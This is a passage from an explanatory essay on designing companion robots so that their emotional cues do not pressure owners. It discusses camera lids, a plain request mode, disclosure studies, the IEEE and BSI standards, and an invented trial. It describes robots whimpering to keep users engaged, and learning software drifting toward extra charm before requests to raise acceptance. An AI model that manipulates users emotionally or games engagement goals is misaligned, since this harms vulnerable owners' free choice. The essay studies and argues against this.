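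The simplest way to do this is to use the eyelid as the camera cover. An opaque lid over the lens blocks the view whatever the software does. If the robot has other cameras, they need lids too, or closing the eyelids has to cut their power. Putting a lid over a decorative eye while a camera in the chest keeps working would be worse than having no lid, because people would think the robot couldn't see them.

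Windl, Leusmann and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Communication Patterns for Domestic Robots*, looked for the clearest ways to show that a robot's camera, microphone or internet connection is off. Focus groups with 22 people produced 86 ideas. In 33 of them the robot physically blocks the function, and in the other 53 it only signals that the function is off, for example with a light or a gesture. The researchers then had 1,720 people each read a description of one idea and rate it.

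People felt that their privacy was best protected when the robot covered its camera, detached its microphone or pulled out the microphone's cable. They gave the lowest privacy ratings to a robot that faced the wall to stop filming, covered its ears with its hands or parked against a pillow to block sound. A robot's microphone may not be in its ears, so covering them may not block sound. One focus group member said that a robot covering its eyes should just turn off its camera.

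Several focus group members also noted that a cover works even if the company is dishonest, whereas people can trust a light only as much as they trust the company behind it. The ratings are limited evidence because only 20 people rated each idea, most ideas scored about equally well, and everyone was judging a sentence about an imaginary robot. The study doesn't show whether owners would notice a lid at home after the first week.

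Microphones are harder because nobody can see whether one is covered. A switch could cut the microphone's power, with a light on the same circuit so that software can't turn off the light while the microphone is still on. But, as the focus groups noticed, a robot with its microphone off can't hear anyone tell it to wake up, so Ruth would have to walk over and press the switch.

### Making requests without emotion

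Designers can also keep emotional displays out of any request for data, money or more time. In the experiments described earlier, a plea from Nao and a touch on the hand each changed how some people responded.

Engineers could list every such request and have each one trigger a plain mode, in which the robot stays where it is, touches nobody, uses its ordinary voice and names the company that wants the answer. It responds to "no" exactly as it does to "yes", perhaps with "All right", and doesn't raise the subject again for a set period. The company could also make the request by letter or in an app instead, so that Ruth wouldn't have to refuse her companion.

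A robot that learns from experience needs more than plain mode. If its software learns to get more requests accepted, the robot may become especially charming in the ten minutes before each one. Engineers would have to keep acceptance rates and conversation length out of the software's training goals.

Many people seem to want machines to speak more plainly. In the survey by Alberts and colleagues, 61 percent of respondents preferred neutral, to-the-point language, though they were mostly thinking of phone notifications. A companion robot that suddenly became unemotional could unsettle its owner, much as Nao's outburst seems to have confused people who had known it only as businesslike. Nobody seems to have tested a plain mode on robots in people's homes.

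### Switches, exits and short memories

China plans to require humanoids to have an emotional mode that owners can turn off, so designers will have to decide which cues are emotional. Some social cues are practical. A robot that looks at the person speaking shows that it is listening, and Berzuk and colleagues describe robots that hesitate before taking plates from a restaurant table so that people have time to react. With the emotional mode off, a robot should no longer droop, whimper or say "I missed you", but it should still look at speakers and hesitate before acting. All its other functions should keep working.

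The default setting probably matters more than the switch. In the survey by Alberts and colleagues, only 13 percent of respondents mentioned wanting to customise how systems speak to them, so many owners may never look for the switch. The robot could ask owners which setting they want at set-up, and again after a month, when they know what they are choosing.

Users should be able to stop using a robot in one step. The robot should give one short reply to a goodbye and then stop talking, the off switch should work on the first press, and owners should be able to cancel the subscription without going through the robot. Participants in workshops run by Alberts and colleagues wanted to be able to pause a session with a therapy chatbot or leave its questions unanswered. A companion robot could offer the same options by not pressing users for a reply when they stay silent.

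With local processing, the robot analyses an image on its own chip and discards it, so nothing has to reach the company. This would address a common worry. In another survey by Windl and colleagues, 22 of 90 people raised a home assistant's internet connection as a concern, and 20 mentioned its camera.

Short retention periods limit how much personal data a robot accumulates. Suppose a robot stores one label for Ruth's mood every ten minutes for 16 hours a day. After a year it holds 35,040 labels, enough to show roughly when her sister fell ill. If it deletes each label after 24 hours, it never holds more than 96. But then it won't be able to ask about her sister later, unless it lets Ruth choose what to keep by asking, "Shall I remember that?"

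Neither measure prevents manipulation. A robot can infer on its own chip that Ruth is lonely, use that inference within a minute to keep her talking, and delete it on schedule.

### What transparency changes

*Improving Robot Transparency* (Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson, 2017) tested whether people understand a robot better when they can see its decision process. Some participants watched a video of the robot online, and others saw it in person. In each group, some people also saw a live display with a simplified diagram of what the robot's software was doing at each moment. In both groups, those who saw the display understood the robot's behaviour substantially better.

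A display like this could show Ruth what set off a whimper, but the researchers measured understanding, not whether people gave in to a request. In one condition, better understanding also went with a stronger impression that the robot was "thinking", so showing people how a robot works doesn't always make it seem more like a machine.

Reminders that a robot is only a robot have mixed effects. In *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities* (2020), Caroline van Straten and colleagues had 144 children aged eight and nine interact with a Nao robot. The children who were told that it lacked human capacities such as emotions and self-consciousness saw it as less humanlike and trusted it less, but felt just as close to it as the others. Such reminders might make a child more careful about what she tells a robot, but wouldn't necessarily make it easier for her to leave.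 The experiment covered a single meeting, so it can't show how reminders affect a bond that has lasted a year.

Disclosing that a system is a machine has a much larger effect when people would otherwise mistake it for a person. The evidence comes from telephone sales, not robots. In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Xueming Luo and colleagues studied more than 6,200 customers who received sales calls from people or from software. Telling customers at the start that the caller was a machine cut purchases by almost 80 percent. Without being told, those customers could easily have believed they were talking to a person, whereas someone using a wheeled robot can see that it is a machine.

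Writers on AI and emotion disagree about how much to expect from disclosure. *Feeling Machines* (2025) recommends clear and persistent notices on all emotionally responsive AI, with stronger ones in mental health, education and care. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), which is about chatbots, argues that learning from a label or disclaimer that a chatbot is a machine doesn't necessarily protect people from emotional manipulation. Babel and colleagues cite Marchegiani's similar argument that people can keep applying human social norms to a chatbot even when they know what it is.

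Sceptics of disclosure seem right about most adults who own a social robot, since they already know it is a robot. Disclosure also fails with people whose dementia makes them forget it, and with a four-year-old who hears "I am a robot" much as she would hear "I am a bear" from a toy bear. If a child has believed for a year that the robot is a person, someone also has to decide when and how to tell her that it isn't, which Babel and colleagues call the "Santa Claus AI" problem.

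Even when a reminder that the robot is a machine works, it may leave out what the user needs to know. At bedtime Ruth needs to know who will get the footage, and she can't learn that from "I am just a robot." One sentence explaining the purpose of a request would probably help her more than repeated reminders that a robot is making it.

### Respectful treatment

Alberts and colleagues used their participants' complaints to draw up five recommendations for systems that talk to people:

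- Be open about what the system can do and what the people behind it want. Even a pretence that fools nobody can feel patronising.
- Let people negotiate how the system treats them, or reach a person who will understand.
- Don't assume that people need help they haven't asked for.
- Don't reduce people to predictions from other users who resemble them.
- Respect personal boundaries, even when the system has enough data to be more personal.

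Protecting user choice takes more than preventing manipulation, because a robot could follow every rule about requests and still undermine that choice. A care robot that offers its arm each time a user stands up implies that she can't manage, even though it isn't designed to get anything from her. It could ask her once whether she wants the help and remember the answer.

In their advice on boundaries, Alberts and colleagues suggest that people should not feel too "watched", even if they are, and one participant asked for "some kind of figment of privacy". In a robot, this would conflict with keeping sensor states visible, because hiding a recording light to spare someone's feelings is hidden state deception. It would be better for the robot to record less, so that it has less to show.

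The participants were all aged 18 to 60, so no children or older people contributed to these recommendations. One workshop group, however, thought humanlike behaviour was more appropriate in a companion robot for older people than elsewhere.

### What the standards ask for

The engineers' association IEEE publishes standards on both emotion and transparency. Its *Standard for Ethical Considerations in Emulated Empathy* (IEEE 7014, 2024) covers systems that detect, measure, respond to or simulate emotions. It gives guidance on developing, deploying and retiring such systems. The guidance on retiring them would have been useful to Moxie's makers.

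Before publication, Ben Bland, who chaired the working group, described its concerns in IEEE's *How do you feel about machines that can read your emotions?*. The group wanted meaningful consent and limits on how companies use intimate data. Bland also wrote that makers must explain how a system selects emotional data, builds a model of someone's feelings and acts on it. Ruth would then learn that the robot has a microphone, and also that it scores her mood and changes its voice in response.

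An extension, IEEE's *Recommended Practice for Ethical Considerations of Emulated Empathy* (2026), covers general-purpose AI sold as a companion or assistant. It contains 29 recommendations. According to Emotional AI Lab's *The first ethical standard for AI companions*, these include avoiding flattery and engagement tricks and designing for wellbeing instead of "time-on-app". A robot that talks through a general-purpose language model could well fall within its scope, but a furry robot that makes sounds without talking probably would not.

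IEEE 7001, published in 2021, is a transparency standard. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) explains the draft, which sets out levels of transparency that an assessor can test, with separate scales for groups such as users, accident investigators and lawyers. At one of the higher levels for users, a person can ask a robot why it just did something and get a brief answer immediately. This would be an excellent test for a companion robot. If the robot whimpers because this makes people stay longer, an honest answer would expose a problem with the design that the company could not fix by rewording the answer.

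The standard leaves room for interpretation. *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* describes an experiment in which researchers applied the standard by having the robot give more and better information, with matching gestures, and by putting up signs in the room. These measures were for the public and bystanders as well as users. A sign might at least have warned Ruth's neighbour about the microphone.

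The British standard BS 8611 treats ethics as a form of risk assessment, in which designers identify ethical hazards and then remove or reduce them. BSI's *BS 8611:2023* (2023) defines these hazards broadly enough to include psychological and social ones. The method suits affective design because a team can record "owner feels guilty when refusing" as a hazard in the same way as a sharp edge. The 2016 edition also advised that robots should not be able to deceive, according to IBTimes UK's *British Standards Institution releases official robot guidelines aimed at keeping humans safe*. Read literally, that advice would rule out a robot seal that seems to enjoy being stroked.

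IEEE 7014 is free to read, while BSI lists its guide at £232. All of these documents are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

### A test that a team could run

Suppose a company that makes a companion robot for older people wants to know whether the robot pressures its owners. The company and all the numbers in this example are invented.

The team lists everything the robot does that an owner might read as a feeling. This includes behaviour the robot has learned on its own, which the team can find only by watching the robot in volunteers' homes. Beside each item, the team notes the decision it accompanies and who gains from it.

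| Emotional cue | Decision it accompanies | Who gains | What the team does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rolls to the door and looks up | None | Owner | Keeps it |
| Purrs when stroked | None | Owner | Keeps it |
| Whimpers at "goodbye" | Staying longer | Company | Removes it |
| Softens its voice, droops after a "no" | Leaving the camera on at night | Owner and company | Tests it |

The whimper doesn't need an experiment, because nobody on the team can say how it helps the owner. But the team does need to run one on the droop, because the product manager believes it makes people take the risk of falling seriously.

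The team randomly assigns 240 owners to two groups. Both groups hear the same words about falls and about how the company uses the footage. In one group, the robot also softens its voice, and if an owner refuses, it droops and lets them reconsider. The robot records nothing during the test, whatever the owners answer. The team decides in advance to drop the emotional display if it raises acceptance by more than 10 percentage points.

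| Invented results | Plain request | With emotional display |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed in week 1 | 48 of 120 (40%) | 78 of 120 (65%) |
| Could say what the footage was for | 96 of 120 (80%) | 94 of 120 (78%) |
| Agreed in week 8 | 44 of 110 (40%) | 77 of 110 (70%) |

The display raised acceptance by 25 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 12 points. Refusals fell from 72 to 42, so roughly four in ten people who would have refused accepted instead. Owners in both groups understood the request about equally well, which suggests that the display changed their answers without changing what they knew. Acceptance did not double, so the effect falls below the threshold that Luguri and Strahilevitz proposed. It is still large enough to fail the team's own rule, so the team removes the droop.

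An average can hide a larger effect on the people most at risk. Among the 80 owners over the age of 80, 16 of 40 agreed to the plain request and 30 of 40 agreed when the robot drooped, a gap of 35 percentage points. Among everyone else, the gap was 20 points. The groups are too small to show that the oldest owners are more susceptible, but the difference is large enough to justify another test. The company could not have found this difference by testing its own staff, who are mostly in their thirties.

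If the robot were for children, the team would need agreement from both the child and a parent. The team would also have to stop the test if a child became upset and explain afterwards, in words the child could understand, that the robot had not been sad.

Testers can check refusal and exit in an afternoon by refusing a request 50 times and saying goodbye 50 times, in different words. They count how often the robot asks again and check that every function still works afterwards. For example, the robot might ask again nine times, always after "not now", because its software doesn't recognise the phrase as a refusal, which is an anti-pattern that is easy to fix.

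By week 8, ten people have dropped out of each group and the gap is 30 points. Given the margin of error, the team can't say that the effect has grown, but there is no sign that owners have learned to ignore the droop. At the end, the team explains the experiment to everyone, asks the question again plainly, and this time acts on the answer.

A start-up may not have 240 customers. With 20 people in each group, the margin of error would be about 30 points, so even a 25-point gap could be chance. A small company that finds "no significant difference" has not shown that its robot is harmless, and would do better to leave the display out.

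### Ruth's bedtime request, redesigned

The company could have the robot ask Ruth one afternoon in her first week, in plain mode, instead of at bedtime. The robot would ask only about detecting falls. It would explain that the camera would watch for falls at night and alert her daughter, that the robot would analyse the images itself and delete them within seconds, and that Ruth could change her mind at any time. If Ruth wanted her daughter there for the conversation, the robot would wait.

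The company asks Ruth for training footage in a separate letter under its own name, and the robot never mentions the request. If she doesn't reply, the company treats that as a refusal.

At night the robot does what Ruth chose. If she said no, the lids close over the lenses, and she can push them down with a finger to make sure. The robot doesn't sigh or ask again. If she said yes, the eyes stay open and a small light stays on. Some people will find this unpleasant in a dark bedroom, but the company must not close the lids and use a second camera instead, because Ruth would then be undressing in front of a robot that appeared to be asleep. She might prefer an alarm pendant, which needs no camera, and the robot should mention that option in the afternoon conversation.

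### What restraint costs

Removing the droop could leave some people less safe. In the hypothetical trial, 30 more owners agreed to the camera when the robot drooped than when it asked plainly, and the camera might have brought one of them help sooner after a fall. A company that removes the droop accepts that risk on behalf of the robots' owners. The best defence for removing it is that the owners knew about the risk of falls when they decided. The company can still improve the plain explanation or offer a sensor that people mind less.

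Babel and colleagues concede that learning and therapy may also suffer. The children who learned what Nao lacked trusted it less, and a robot teacher may need some of that trust. McStay (2025) notes in *Emulated Empathy* that imitating empathy may make systems more engaging and accessible, but also more manipulative.

Much of this loss is avoidable because the restraint on emotional expression applies only to requests. A reading robot can cheer when a child sounds out a hard word and still say goodbye without urging the child to stay. An exercise coach is a harder case because "five more minutes, you can do it" is an emotional request for more time, but that kind of encouragement is also why the user wanted a coach. A sensible exception would allow encouragement toward a goal that the user or a physiotherapist set beforehand, and would end when the user reaches it.

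The commercial cost is harder to remove through design. If the invented results held for 10,000 owners, asking plainly would leave the company with 2,500 fewer cameras switched on, and a competitor whose robot drooped would collect more footage and could build better software. Luo's telephone experiment suggests how much a single honest sentence can reduce sales. Restraint recovers some of the loss, since emotional pressure puts some customers off. But a company may never learn that this was why a customer left a year later, whereas it sees the lost consents within a week.

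Large buyers could change this calculation. Unlike Ruth, who is buying one robot, a care home chain that orders 500 can ask for results like those in the tables above before it signs, and can write plain mode and the off switch into the contract.
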